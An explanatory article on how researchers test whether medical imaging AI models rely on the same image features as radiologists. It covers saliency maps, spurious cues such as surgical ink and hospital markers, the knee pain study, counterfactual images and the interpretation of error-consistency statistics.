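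Both explanations are plausible for tubes and other medical devices. The network recognised them very well, with an AUC of 0.97, but the most highlighted point fell on a device only 36% of the time. The network may have used something that often accompanies a device, such as the appearance of X-rays taken at the bedside. Or it may have used the tube itself, but the highlighting was on a grid too coarse to trace it.

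Saporta and colleagues set out the possible combinations, which this table summarises.

| | Map describes the model well | Map describes the model badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Model relies on the diseased area** | Good match with the expert | Poor match |
| **Model relies on something else** | Poor match | Poor match |

A poor match therefore doesn't show that a model relies on different parts of the image than a radiologist does. A good match isn't conclusive either, because a bad map could highlight the diseased area by accident. Covering the highlighted area and checking whether the model's score falls would be a more direct test. The main comparison included only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding. On the full set, which included the network's mistakes, Grad-CAM's overlap with the radiologists' outlines tended to increase with the network's confidence, but the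 correlation was weak (0.285 across all ten findings).

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a much closer match. On 912 CT images, Grad-CAM had an average IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines of lung tumours and a hit rate of 91%. The highest human IoU in the chest X-ray study was also 0.72, for an enlarged heart, but the images and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The match would be easier to interpret alongside the IoU between radiologists on the same scans.

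Some newer networks produce the map as part of classifying the image. *MedicalPatchNet* classifies small patches of a chest X-ray separately and then combines the results, so researchers can see how much each patch contributed without estimating it afterwards. This removes much of the uncertainty about the map, although a patch can contain several features and the map doesn't show which of them the network used. The network's average AUC for the same ten findings was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for a conventional network.

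### Five percent of the pixels can be enough

Even an accurate map of the image parts that are sufficient for an answer may not show everything a model uses. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2021), Carter, Jain and colleagues searched for small sets of pixels that were enough for a network to classify a picture confidently, by gradually masking the pixels that mattered least to the network's confidence.

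Networks trained on CIFAR-10, the collection of tiny photographs that Liu and colleagues used, remained confident with 95% of the image masked, which left only about 51 of its 1,024 pixels. People could not recognise anything meaningful in those pixels. But the patterns were not simply noise, because they also helped to predict the labels of new photographs from the same collection.

This shows that a region can be enough for a network to classify an image even though no person would choose that region. It doesn't show that the network doesn't use the rest of the image. For example, a network might recognise a frog from either its body or a few pixels at the edge of the photograph, so masking only one of them would leave the answer unchanged.

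Likewise, if a network still detects a cancer in a mammogram after a researcher covers the area that a radiologist marked, it must be able to use something outside that area. It may still use the mass when the whole image is visible. Researchers have to remove only a given region to test whether the network needs it, and remove everything else to test whether that region is sufficient. As with the blurred mammograms, either change may alter the network's answer just by making the image unfamiliar.

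### Looking at something and using it

Eye tracking records where a radiologist looks without relying on self-report. But a radiologist can look directly at a nodule without recognising it, notice one out of the corner of their eye, or look at a healthy area for comparison. The cursor traces in CheXthought are more deliberate, but they still record what people chose to point at rather than what changed their diagnosis.

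Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues (2021) compared the gaze of five radiologists with saliency maps in *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods*. On one "shuffled" measure, which uses gaze from other images as a control, Grad-CAM's maps matched a radiologist's gaze about as well as other radiologists' gaze did. Radiologists look at the middle of nearly every chest X-ray, so without this control, a map could score well just by highlighting the middle.

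The analysis did not separate the diseases, so it can't show whether the map for pneumonia, for example, matched where radiologists looked when considering pneumonia.

### Does training on gaze change a model's mistakes?

A model trained to focus on the parts of an image where radiologists look might also make more human-like mistakes. *Seeing Through Experts' Eyes* (Lee, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes GazeX, a vision-language model trained this way. Lee and colleagues used recordings of five radiologists who described chest X-rays aloud while a device tracked their eyes. They linked each finding a radiologist mentioned to the places where that radiologist had looked in the previous 2.5 seconds.

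GazeX learned from these recordings to predict where a radiologist would look for a given finding, reproduce the sequence of places they looked, and put shuffled sequences back in order. The 2.5-second window makes the training data somewhat imprecise, because a radiologist may have noticed the finding earlier and spent those seconds comparing it with the healthy lung.

The training did make GazeX better at predicting gaze. The correlation between its predicted gaze positions and the radiologists' was 0.63 in both the horizontal and vertical directions. For Qwen2-VL, the general-purpose model GazeX is based on, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.37, even after training on boxes derived from the same gaze recordings.

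GazeX's gaze maps scored 0.89 against those of each of two radiologists on a different measure of similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. The two radiologists scored 0.94 against each other. These figures are probably inflated, because all five radiologists looked mostly at the lungs and heart. Comparing gaze maps from different X-rays would show how much of the similarity is specific to each X-ray.

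Judged against the radiologists' majority verdict, GazeX also missed fewer findings than Qwen2-VL, and more of the findings it reported were correct, Lee and colleagues found. Removing any of the three gaze tasks made GazeX less accurate, so the tasks seem to have helped. But the gaze itself may not have been responsible, because any additional training on where findings are located might have had a similar effect.

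The published totals don't show whether the remaining mistakes became more like those of radiologists. Suppose gaze training reduces a model's misses from 100 to 80. The remaining 80 will overlap more with radiologists' misses if radiologists also detect the 20 findings the model now detects, and less if radiologists miss them.

GazeX could predict a radiologist's gaze correctly but base its diagnosis on something else, because the predicted positions are a separate part of its output. Researchers could test this by blacking out the predicted area and checking whether the diagnosis changes, as Lotfinia and colleagues did with the areas radiologists marked.

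To test whether training on gaze recordings changes which mistakes a model makes, researchers could train two copies of the same model, one with the correct recordings and the other with recordings from different X-rays. They could then compute each copy's error consistency with a new group of radiologists, using a reference standard that doesn't depend on those radiologists' verdicts. If the first copy had a clearly higher kappa at similar accuracy, the correct gaze recordings would be the most likely reason.

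## When a model departs from the experts, has it found a false cue or a real sign?

Suppose we add a third model to the invented mammogram study. It responds to a faint texture in the tissue that no radiologist has noticed, and ignores the margin of the mass and the hospital's name. The disease itself produces this texture, which appears in 80 of the 100 cancers and 20 of the 100 harmless masses and is unrelated to the margin. Comparing this model with the reader gives the same four cells as comparing the model that reads the hospital's name with the reader.

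One of these models has found a new sign of cancer, and the other would do no better than chance at any third hospital. Error consistency is 0 for both, so it can't distinguish them. Altering the images helps only partly. Blurring them would show that the third model relies on fine detail, but not whether that detail comes from the tumour or the scanner. Makino and colleagues had the same uncertainty about the fine detail their mammography networks used.

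A feature that experts don't use can still be a real sign of disease. Radiologists learn the signs that earlier radiologists could see, name and teach. A pattern too faint to notice, or spread too thinly across the image, would never have entered a textbook, however well it predicted disease. A faint texture that the cancer produces is a real sign, whereas a hospital's name in the corner of the image is a false cue, because it depends only on where the patient went for the scan.

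### Ink on a mole

Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether this ink affected a skin cancer classifier approved as a medical device in Europe. Its developers had trained it on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images, which are photographs taken through a magnifying instrument.

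The researchers photographed 130 lesions (23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles) before and after marking the skin beside them with ink. They then cropped the images to remove the marks. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Version of the image | Melanomas detected (of 23) | False alarms (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
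| Cropped to the lesion | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

The false alarm rate rose from 16% to 54%. (So the 40% rise that Makino and colleagues mention for such a device is in percentage points.) Ink can't turn a harmless mole into a melanoma, so the 41 extra false alarms must be mistakes, and the ink is the only thing the researchers deliberately changed.

The AUC fell much less than the specificity because ink raised the scores of melanomas and harmless moles alike. This has nearly the same effect as lowering the decision threshold, and the classifier still ranked most melanomas above most moles. Every lesion in this experiment had ink. In a clinic where only some do, an inked mole could easily score higher than a melanoma without ink, and the AUC would probably fall more.

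Cropping isolates the effect of ink less well than adding ink does. The cropped images produced only 3 false alarms, compared with 17 for the images that never had ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the ink's effect. It also removed the surrounding skin and made the lesion fill more of the picture, and either change could have reduced the false alarms.

Winkler and colleagues compared the classifier's outputs on images with and without ink, so they didn't need dermatologists to read the images. But someone with medical knowledge first had to suspect the ink and know that it was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Saliency maps also linked the ink to the false alarms. The problem probably arose because melanomas in the training images had ink more often than harmless moles did, but the researchers didn't train a new classifier to test this.

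Later, Winkler, Sies and colleagues added scale bars, the small rulers that show a lesion's size, to dermoscopic images. Four of the bars reduced a classifier's specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. Two of them also reduced its AUC from 0.953 without a bar to 0.848 and 0.520. An AUC of 0.520 is close to guessing, so that bar did more than raise all the scores.

### Pneumonia models at another hospital

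The invented model that reads the hospital's name has a close counterpart in real research. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels showed pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% from Indiana.

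A network trained on X-rays from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined. Its AUC was 0.815 on patients from Indiana. It also did worse on each training hospital separately, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

A network can do better on two hospitals together than on either alone because the AUC depends on how it ranks pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In the combined test set, roughly three-quarters of these pairs consist of a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it. A network can rank all of them correctly just by giving higher scores to X-rays from Mount Sinai. Zech and colleagues calculated that a rule using only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.861.

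The network could only have done this if the X-rays reveal where they come from. The researchers therefore trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to tell left from right, but covering that corner would not have removed every clue. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty.

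Since they couldn't remove the cue, they varied how well it predicted pneumonia. They assembled five training sets, each with 10,000 patients per hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but divided the cases differently between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
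| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital an X-ray came from did not help predict pneumonia, the network did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals. The more the hospital helped predict pneumonia, the better the network did on the two hospitals it was trained on, but it did not improve on X-rays from Indiana. Only 39 of the 3,807 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so those figures are imprecise and the table can't establish that the networks became worse at recognising it.

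A network can also use a false cue and real signs together. The network trained on data from both NIH and Mount Sinai had a higher AUC in Indiana than networks trained on either hospital alone, which scored 0.725 (NIH) and 0.756 (Mount Sinai). Those differences may be due to chance, but they give no reason to think that the network trained on both relied only on the false cue.

Zech and colleagues had no radiologists read the X-rays for comparison. A computer program (or, for Indiana, human curators) extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. At Mount Sinai, the program counted an X-ray as positive even if the report only raised pneumonia as a possibility. Some of what the network learned about the hospital may therefore have come from this labelling rule rather than from differences between patients.

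People did help identify one cue by looking through the images. A network could distinguish X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its inpatient wards without error. The researchers noticed only afterwards that the two used machines from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's X-rays had inverted colours, with air shown as white. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%), so even a model built for one hospital could use the difference between the images to predict pneumonia.

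### A network trained on patients' pain

Real signs that experts overlook are harder to demonstrate, because experts often supply the labels used to judge the model. In a 2021 study of knee X-rays, Emma Pierson and four co-authors avoided this problem by using the patients' own reports of pain as labels.

Radiologists usually grade osteoarthritis of the knee from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which is decades old and comes from research on white British patients. The grade predicts pain rather poorly, and Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. One possible reason is that causes outside the knee, such as stress, make their pain worse. Another is that their X-rays show damage that the scale doesn't count.

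Pierson's team had X-rays and pain scores from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. They trained a network on about two-thirds of them to predict the pain score that patients reported for each knee, from 0 (worst) to 100 (none). For the other 1,295 people, they then fitted this equation:

pain score = a + b × group + c × severity

Here "group" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for others, and b is the gap in pain between Black patients and others whose knees look equally severe. The researchers fitted the equation without any measure of severity, then with the radiologists' grade, and finally with the network's prediction.

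| Measure of severity | Remaining gap in pain | Share of the gap accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6 points | |
| Radiologists' grade | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's prediction | 6.1 points | 43% |

A network trained to reproduce the radiologists' grade could not have achieved this. If it had learned the task perfectly, its output would have been the grade, which accounts for 9% of the gap. Every departure from the grade would have counted as an error during training, including the departures that predict pain. With pain as the target, the network could depart from the radiologists wherever doing so improved the prediction. (The team also had it predict the grade and 18 other features that radiologists score, to steer it towards medically relevant parts of the image, but pain was the main target.)

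### Could the knee network be using a false cue?

Pain scores don't come from radiologists, but they could still correlate with something irrelevant in the X-ray. Heavier patients tend to have more knee pain, for example, and body weight probably shows in a knee X-ray. Pierson's team therefore checked whether the network predicted pain better than the grade did among patients of similar weight, and it did. It also did better within each racial, income and education group. Its prediction still helped predict pain after the team accounted for age, sex, weight, previous injuries and the site where each patient joined the study.

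If the network could recognise a patient's race from the X-ray, it could predict more pain for Black patients without finding any additional damage, which would make the gap seem to shrink. The network also predicts pain within each racial group, so it does more than recognise race, but recognising race could still account for part of the 43%.

Another of the team's experiments gives better evidence. They trained a network on no Black patients, so it could not have learned that Black patients report more pain. The network still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the gap as the radiologists' grade did. Networks trained on mixed groups of the same size accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. The team credits the improvement to the diversity of the patients, which could have exposed the networks to kinds of damage that are less common in white patients. Some of the improvement could also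 come from recognising race, and this experiment can't separate the two explanations.

The network also predicted later pain. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose predictions were one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at later visits. That would be surprising if the network had only learned a quirk of how technicians took the first X-ray.

Nobody knows what the network detected. Covering small areas of the X-ray one at a time showed that the space between the bones and its surroundings affected the prediction, but not which features there mattered. The 19 features that radiologists score explained 73% of the variation in the network's predictions, but accounting for them hardly changed how well those predictions tracked pain. Pierson's team takes this as evidence that the network does more than reweigh known features.

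There are reasons to doubt that conclusion. For most of the 19 features, radiologists had scored only the patients who ever developed visible osteoarthritis, and the team entered zeros for everyone else. Radiologists' scores are also coarse and somewhat inconsistent. The network may partly be measuring familiar features, such as bony spurs, more precisely than the scores do, or measuring them in patients whom nobody scored, which would still be useful but wouldn't amount to finding a new sign.

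The effect is also modest for individual patients. The network explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grade, so both leave most of it unexplained.

### Changing an image until the answer flips

Covering part of an X-ray can't isolate a feature such as colour or texture, which may extend across the whole image. A *counterfactual image* is an altered copy of an image that gets a different answer from the model. If a classifier labels a lesion malignant but labels a slightly paler copy harmless, its answer probably depends on the colour.

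In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used such images to examine five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from similar-looking lesions. Two of the five came from smartphone apps.

1. Train a generative model, which produces images, together with the classifier. Reward it for copies that look realistic, stay close to the original and get the desired answer.
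2. Use it to make two copies of each image, one that the classifier calls harmless and one that it calls malignant.
3. Discard copies that fail to get the desired answer or have visible flaws.
4. Show the remaining pairs in random order to two dermatologists, who don't know which copy is which. They independently judge which one looks more like a melanoma and write down what differs.

The third step relies on the classifier and the dermatologists, and the fourth turns thousands of image pairs into a list of named features. The method also narrows the possible causes of a disagreement to a short list, because when the dermatologist picks the copy that the classifier calls harmless, the two disagree about the effect of a particular change.

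The classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists also use, such as the pattern of pigment in the lesion. They also relied on the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph, which DeGrave and colleagues call potentially undesirable. All five did poorly on a collection of images that none of them had trained on, but this result can't show which feature was responsible. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), the peer-reviewed version, presents the procedure as general, and Stanford HAI, an AI research institute, suggests using it in radiology and pathology.

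The main weakness is that the generator can change several things at once. Suppose that darker lesions in the training images often have redder skin around them. To keep its pictures realistic, the generator may darken the lesion and redden the skin together, even if the classifier responds only to the lesion. DeGrave and colleagues modified the training to discourage changes that don't affect the classifier's answer. But if two changes always occur together, the dermatologists' notes can't show how much each contributed. A researcher would then have to change one at a time, which is easy for colour balance and much harder for skin texture.

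Dermatologists can also describe only the changes they notice. If the generator flips the classifier's answer partly through a pattern people can't see, anyone relying on the dermatologists' notes will attribute the flip entirely to the visible changes.

The procedure also doesn't establish whether a feature is a false cue. Colour balance depends on the camera and the lighting, so there is little reason to trust it. Brown spots on the surrounding skin are harder to dismiss, because they can result from sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma. A classifier that uses them may be estimating the patient's risk instead of assessing the lesion itself. That risk could be legitimate information, but it would be a poor basis for deciding which of a patient's many moles to remove.

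### Four tests

Researchers can test a suspected feature by trying the model at a new site, adding or removing the feature, checking whether the feature predicts an outcome that doesn't come from readers, or teaching experts to recognize it. The table gives the results for the three examples with the clearest evidence.

| Test | Ink on moles | Differences between hospitals | Knee pain network |
|---|---|---|---|
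| New site | Not tested | Failed: AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 | Passed at five sites within one research project |
| Adding or removing the feature | Failed: ink caused 41 more false alarms | Failed: making the pneumonia rates equal removed the advantage | Not possible while the feature is unknown |
| Outcome that doesn't come from readers | Not tested | Not tested: labels came from radiologists' reports | Passed: predicted patients' pain, including later pain |
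| Teaching experts | No reason to try | No reason to try | Not possible while the feature is unknown |

For the new-site test, Pierson's team trained the knee network on four of the study's five recruitment sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. On average, the network accounted for 31% of the racial gap in pain, compared with 7% for the radiologists' grade. The network passed, but all five sites belonged to the same research project, and the team calls for tests in independent populations. In a commentary on the study, Gichoya points out that pain is inconsistently documented, which makes such tests hard to arrange.

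A false cue can pass this test if hospitals everywhere follow the practice that creates it. Zech and colleagues give two examples. Chest drains accompany collapsed lungs wherever doctors treat them, and hospitals use portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to go to the radiology department.

A model that uses real signs can also perform worse at a new site, or even later at the same one. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) tested a model for recognising COVID-19 on two sets of chest X-rays from a single institution. Its AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which included patients from almost a year later. The patients, the disease or the way doctors ordered X-rays could have changed in the meantime, so a drop like this does not by itself show that the model used a false cue.

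Adding or removing a feature shows whether the model relies on it, but removing a real sign will also change the model's answer. The test identifies a false cue only if the researcher knows from other evidence that the feature has no bearing on the disease. Researchers know this about ink but not about the fine detail in a mammogram.

When a model is judged against outcomes such as a biopsy result, later pain or death, it can get credit for finding something that readers overlooked. It can also get credit for using false cues, because doctors' decisions are related to outcomes too. Patients who have their X-rays taken in bed are sicker on average, so a model that recognises portable machines could predict deaths quite well without detecting any disease. The adjustments and the held-out sites in the knee study therefore matter as much as the choice of pain as the label.

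In the fourth test, experts study a description of the feature or a set of examples, then read new images without the model's help. A control group gets the same amount of practice. If the trained experts do better than the control group, people can see the sign and use it. The new images should come from a different source, because people can learn false cues too. For example, a student who knew nothing about breast cancer could be 80% accurate on the invented mammograms after learning to read the hospital's name.

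Failure would be harder to interpret, since a real sign may be too faint for people to see. Counterfactual images might help, because a generator could exaggerate whatever makes the knee network predict more pain, and radiologists could try to describe the change. If they succeeded, researchers could add or remove the feature they described and teach it to other radiologists, neither of which is possible now.

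## What besides different features can make readers and models disagree?

A radiologist and a model that rely on the same features can still give different answers. One may require more evidence before answering "cancer", have information that the other lacks, or be inconsistent. So before asking whether a model has found a false cue or a real sign, researchers have to check whether these other causes are enough to explain the disagreement.

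### A stricter threshold

Suppose a reader and a model judge the same 100 cancers. They use the same features and weigh them identically, so they give each cancer the same suspicion score from 0 to 100. The model answers "cancer" when the score is above 50, but the reader does so only when it is above 70. If 80 of the cancers score above 50 and 65 score above 70, the reader and model disagree on the 15 in between, and the model is right about all 15.

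The model reports 15 cancers that the reader doesn't, but this doesn't by itself show that the reader can't see them. The disagreements all go one way. If the two used different features, we would normally expect the reader to find some cancers that the model missed. Kappa also suggests that the features don't differ, because its value across all the cancers is 0.63, the highest possible when one party has a sensitivity of 80% and the other 65%.

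A model that used all the reader's features and one more could also find every cancer the reader finds and some others, so one-sided disagreement doesn't prove a threshold difference. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers can include harmless masses and raise the model's threshold until it gives as many false alarms as the reader. In this example, the threshold would rise to 70 and all 15 disagreements would disappear. A model with a useful extra feature would still find cancers that the reader missed.

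Researchers can also ask readers for a score instead of a yes or no, then check whether the reader and the model rank the cancers in the same order. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* similarly compares the graded evidence behind the answers, which doesn't depend on either side's threshold.

*Comparison of Diagnostic Performance in Mammography Assessment* (Choi, An and colleagues, 2022) gives a likely example. It compared two radiologists, who read together, with the Lunit tool on mammograms of 392 women with breast cancer. The radiologists found 27 cancers that the tool missed, and the tool found 4 that the radiologists missed. In 22 of the 27, the tool had given the cancer's exact location a score, but it was below the cut-off of 10, so no mark appeared on the image.

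Choi and colleagues conclude that the tool could have located these 22 cancers without the cut-off. However, the average score for the 27 cancers was only 2.6, so the threshold would have to be much lower. Every woman in the study had cancer, so we can't tell how many false alarms a lower threshold would cause. If healthy tissue also often scores 2 or 3, the tool hardly distinguished these cancers from normal tissue, and it may still have used different features from the readers. A threshold difference also can't explain the 4 cancers that only the tool found.

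### Readers who change their answers

An inconsistent reader will disagree with a model in both directions. Suppose the reader and the model have the same threshold, but the reader's impressions vary from day to day. Both always recognise 60 of 100 cancers, and the other 40 are borderline. The model always labels the same 20 of these as cancer, while the reader labels each of the 40 as cancer half the time.

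On average, the reader and the model will disagree on 20 cancers, with 10 found only by the reader and 10 only by the model. If the reader judged the images again, the two sets of answers would also differ on about 20 cancers, split evenly in the same way. Inconsistent judgments can therefore produce a pattern that looks just like complementary errors from different features.

Repeat readings can show whether noise plausibly explains a particular case. If the reader misses a cancer once but finds it in four other readings, the miss was probably a slip. If the reader misses it all five times and the model finds it, a lasting difference is the more likely cause. Five readings can still mislead, because a reader who guesses on 40 borderline cancers will miss about one of them all five times by chance.

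Fatigue adds to the noise in people's answers. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, a guide to comparing people with algorithms, points out that an algorithm can repeat a task many times without tiring. Tired people make extra mistakes even if each person sees the images in a different order, and because these mistakes fall on different images, they lower kappa.

Many studies have no repeat readings. In *LAION-C*, each participant saw different pictures, so each picture has only one human answer. The kappas between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45. *LAION-C* interprets this as a large difference in behaviour, but we can't tell how much higher the kappa between two people would have been.

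People can also have very low error consistency with each other. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) compared two groups of people on the same 550 trials, deciding whether two objects matched. The groups were 96.2% and 94.7% accurate, but the error consistency (kappa) between them was only 0.16. A model that was 96.2% accurate had kappas of 0.01 and 0.08 with the two groups.

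The paper concludes that the model does not capture people's errors, but the two groups of people shared only a few more mistakes with each other than with the model. The percentages imply that the groups made 21 and 29 mistakes, with 5 in common. The model made 21 mistakes and shared 1 with the first group and 3 with the second.

In the silhouette test in *More Accurate, Less Human*, kappa between pairs of people ranged from 0.15 to 0.81 and averaged 0.49. The strongest models scored 0.54 to 0.59 against the ten-person panel, above the average for two people but below the 0.62 of the person who agreed best with the panel. The comparison with pairs of people also favors a model that always gives the same answer, because the model adds no noise of its own, while a comparison between two people contains noise from both.

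### More information or less time

Radiologists often know things that aren't in the image the model analyses. In the study by Choi and colleagues, radiologists found 27 cancers that the model missed. Of these, 13 were new or had changed since an earlier mammogram, and 10 had caused symptoms. Another 10 were in neither group, so 6 must have been in both.

Earlier mammograms had influenced the reading for 48% of the cancers that only the radiologists found, compared with 26% of all 392 women. Symptoms were present in 37% of the women with radiologist-only cancers, compared with 46% of all the women. The earlier mammograms are therefore a plausible explanation for some of the disagreements, but there is little sign that knowing about symptoms explains any of them.

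It could still have mattered for individual patients. One woman had a lump that she or her doctor could feel. Her mammogram showed a smooth oval mass 3.7 cm across, which the AI gave a score of 0.85. Choi and colleagues suggest that the AI treated the smooth outline as a sign that the mass was harmless. A radiologist who didn't know about the lump might have made the same judgement from the same feature.

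Researchers could test whether extra information explains a disagreement by asking radiologists to read the current mammogram alone, at the resolution the model receives, and then again weeks later with the patient's history and earlier images. Half of the radiologists should do the two readings in the opposite order, so that practice does not favour one condition. If a radiologist disagrees with the model only when given the extra information, that information can explain the disagreement without any difference in features. The discordant cancers that van Winkel and colleagues studied need the same check, because some of the original readers had earlier mammograms and the AI did not.

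An experimenter can withhold an earlier image from a reader but can't remove what the reader already knows. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* gives the example of looking for pedestrians, where an algorithm has only the skills it was trained on, while a driver also uses everything they know about how pedestrians look and behave.

In experiments with everyday pictures, people often see each image only briefly, so they have less opportunity than the model to use it. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) found that people recognised 69.8% of the objects after 40 milliseconds, 88.4% after 150 milliseconds, and 98.9% with unlimited time. Many of their mistakes after a brief glance were therefore due to lack of time, not to an inability to use the necessary features.

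But limiting people's time did not make their mistakes match the networks'. Even at 40 milliseconds, there were pictures that most people recognised and all the networks got wrong, and others where the reverse was true. The paper concludes that people relied more on the structure of the object and networks more on its details. This disagreement is better evidence that people and networks use different features than one found when only one side had enough time.

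### Performance and competence

The psychologist Chaz Firestone made a more general argument about such constraints in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020). The paper uses the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between what a system knows (*competence*) and what it does on a particular occasion (*performance*). For example, a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim".

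Developmental psychologists use the distinction to avoid underestimating children. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. This suggests they expect unsupported objects to fall, and that they drop toys because they lack control of their hands. Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need similar care, and recommends three ways to make them fairer.

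One way to test whether the limits of human vision contribute to disagreement is to give a model similar limits. Researchers can often change a network's answer by altering an image so slightly that people notice nothing. Elsayed and colleagues altered images to fool networks that received each image through a simulated human retina. To make these networks call a cat a dog, they had to add features that also looked doglike to people, and people who saw the altered picture briefly tended to call it a dog too. The limits of the eye may therefore explain part of the difference between people and ordinary networks.

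Readers and models can also disagree because the model has to choose from a fixed list of labels and the reader doesn't. Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would never call the pattern a crossword, but when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, they picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict. However, *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* cites later work in which changing the images and labels made people seem more or less similar to the networks.

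Firestone's third recommendation is to adapt the task separately for people and models. His example is Ullman and colleagues' experiment with cropped photographs, in which people's recognition dropped suddenly and the models' did not. *Five Points to Check* repeated the experiment with crops chosen for a network. The network's confidence in the correct answer then fell by 0.99 on average at the last reduction, a sharper drop than people's in the original study.

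The network still needed different crops than people did. Firestone acknowledges that this suggests people and the network find different features useful, but considers that less significant than a difference in how recognition works. For a researcher who wants to know which features a model uses, the difference in features matters most. A fairer comparison can remove one claimed difference between people and models but leave that one in place.

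A difference can also pass Firestone's checks and still have an ordinary explanation. As an example of a deep difference, Firestone cites an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which nine networks could hardly learn to tell whether two shapes were the same, a task people find easy. But those networks had at most six layers. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, published the following year, reports that a 50-layer network already trained on photographs learned the task well from 28,000 examples.

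When trained on only 1,000 examples, the larger network again did worse on same-or-different problems than on problems about spatial arrangement. Comparing this result with people's performance is also unfair, because adults have had a lifetime of practice. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* cites other evidence that incidental demands of a task can hide a model's abilities.

### Agreement caused by unequal difficulty

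Factors other than features can also make a reader and a model agree. Suppose a study has 400 women with cancer and 400 healthy women. The reader and the model each have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, and their mistakes are statistically independent within each group.

| | Both right | Only reader wrong | Only model wrong | Both wrong | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 144 | 96 | 96 | 64 | 0 |
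| Healthy | 361 | 19 | 19 | 1 | 0 |
| All images | 505 | 115 | 115 | 65 | 0.18 |

Kappa for all the images is above zero only because the reader and the model both make most of their mistakes on cancers, as in the earlier example of a cautious reader and model.

The size of this effect follows from the fact that the numerator of kappa is twice the covariance between the reader's and the model's correct answers. When mistakes are unrelated within each group, the covariance comes entirely from the difference in accuracy between the groups:

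covariance = share with cancer × share healthy × reader's accuracy gap × model's accuracy gap

Here both gaps are 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35, so the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.35, or about 0.0306. Twice this is about 0.061. Each party is right on 77.5% of all images, so the expected agreement is about 0.651 and kappa is 0.061 / (1 − 0.651), or about 0.18. If either party had been equally accurate on both groups, its gap and kappa would both have been zero.

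The remedy is to analyse the two groups separately, as with any two-answer task. But any property that makes some images harder for everyone can have the same effect. In the study by Choi and colleagues, both the radiologists and the AI were worse at locating cancers in dense breasts than in fatty ones. Analysing the two kinds of breast together could make their mistakes overlap even if they had trouble with different cancers within each kind.

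The large 2021 benchmark by Geirhos and colleagues avoids much of this problem for distorted photographs, according to Klein and colleagues. It computes kappa separately for each strength of each distortion, then averages the results. If it had combined clear pictures with heavily blurred ones, people and models would have shared many mistakes just because nobody can recognise a heavily blurred picture.

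If a researcher wants to know whether a reader and a model both rely on the margin of a mass, computing kappa separately for ragged and smooth margins would remove the agreement that the margin produces. It is safer to separate the images by diagnosis, image quality and other causes of difficulty that aren't the feature being studied.

Biases in a network's decoder, the final step that converts its internal measurements into a category, can also raise kappa. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* attributes high kappas between networks to these biases. Two networks could therefore make the same mistakes because both favour the same answers, even if they extract different information from the image.

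### The same answers from different evidence

A reader and a model may also agree while using different features, because those features usually occur together. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* demonstrates this with line drawings. Each image had one main outline that was either closed or had a gap, surrounded by shorter distracting lines. People identified the closed shape 88% of the time, and a 50-layer network was 99.95% accurate.

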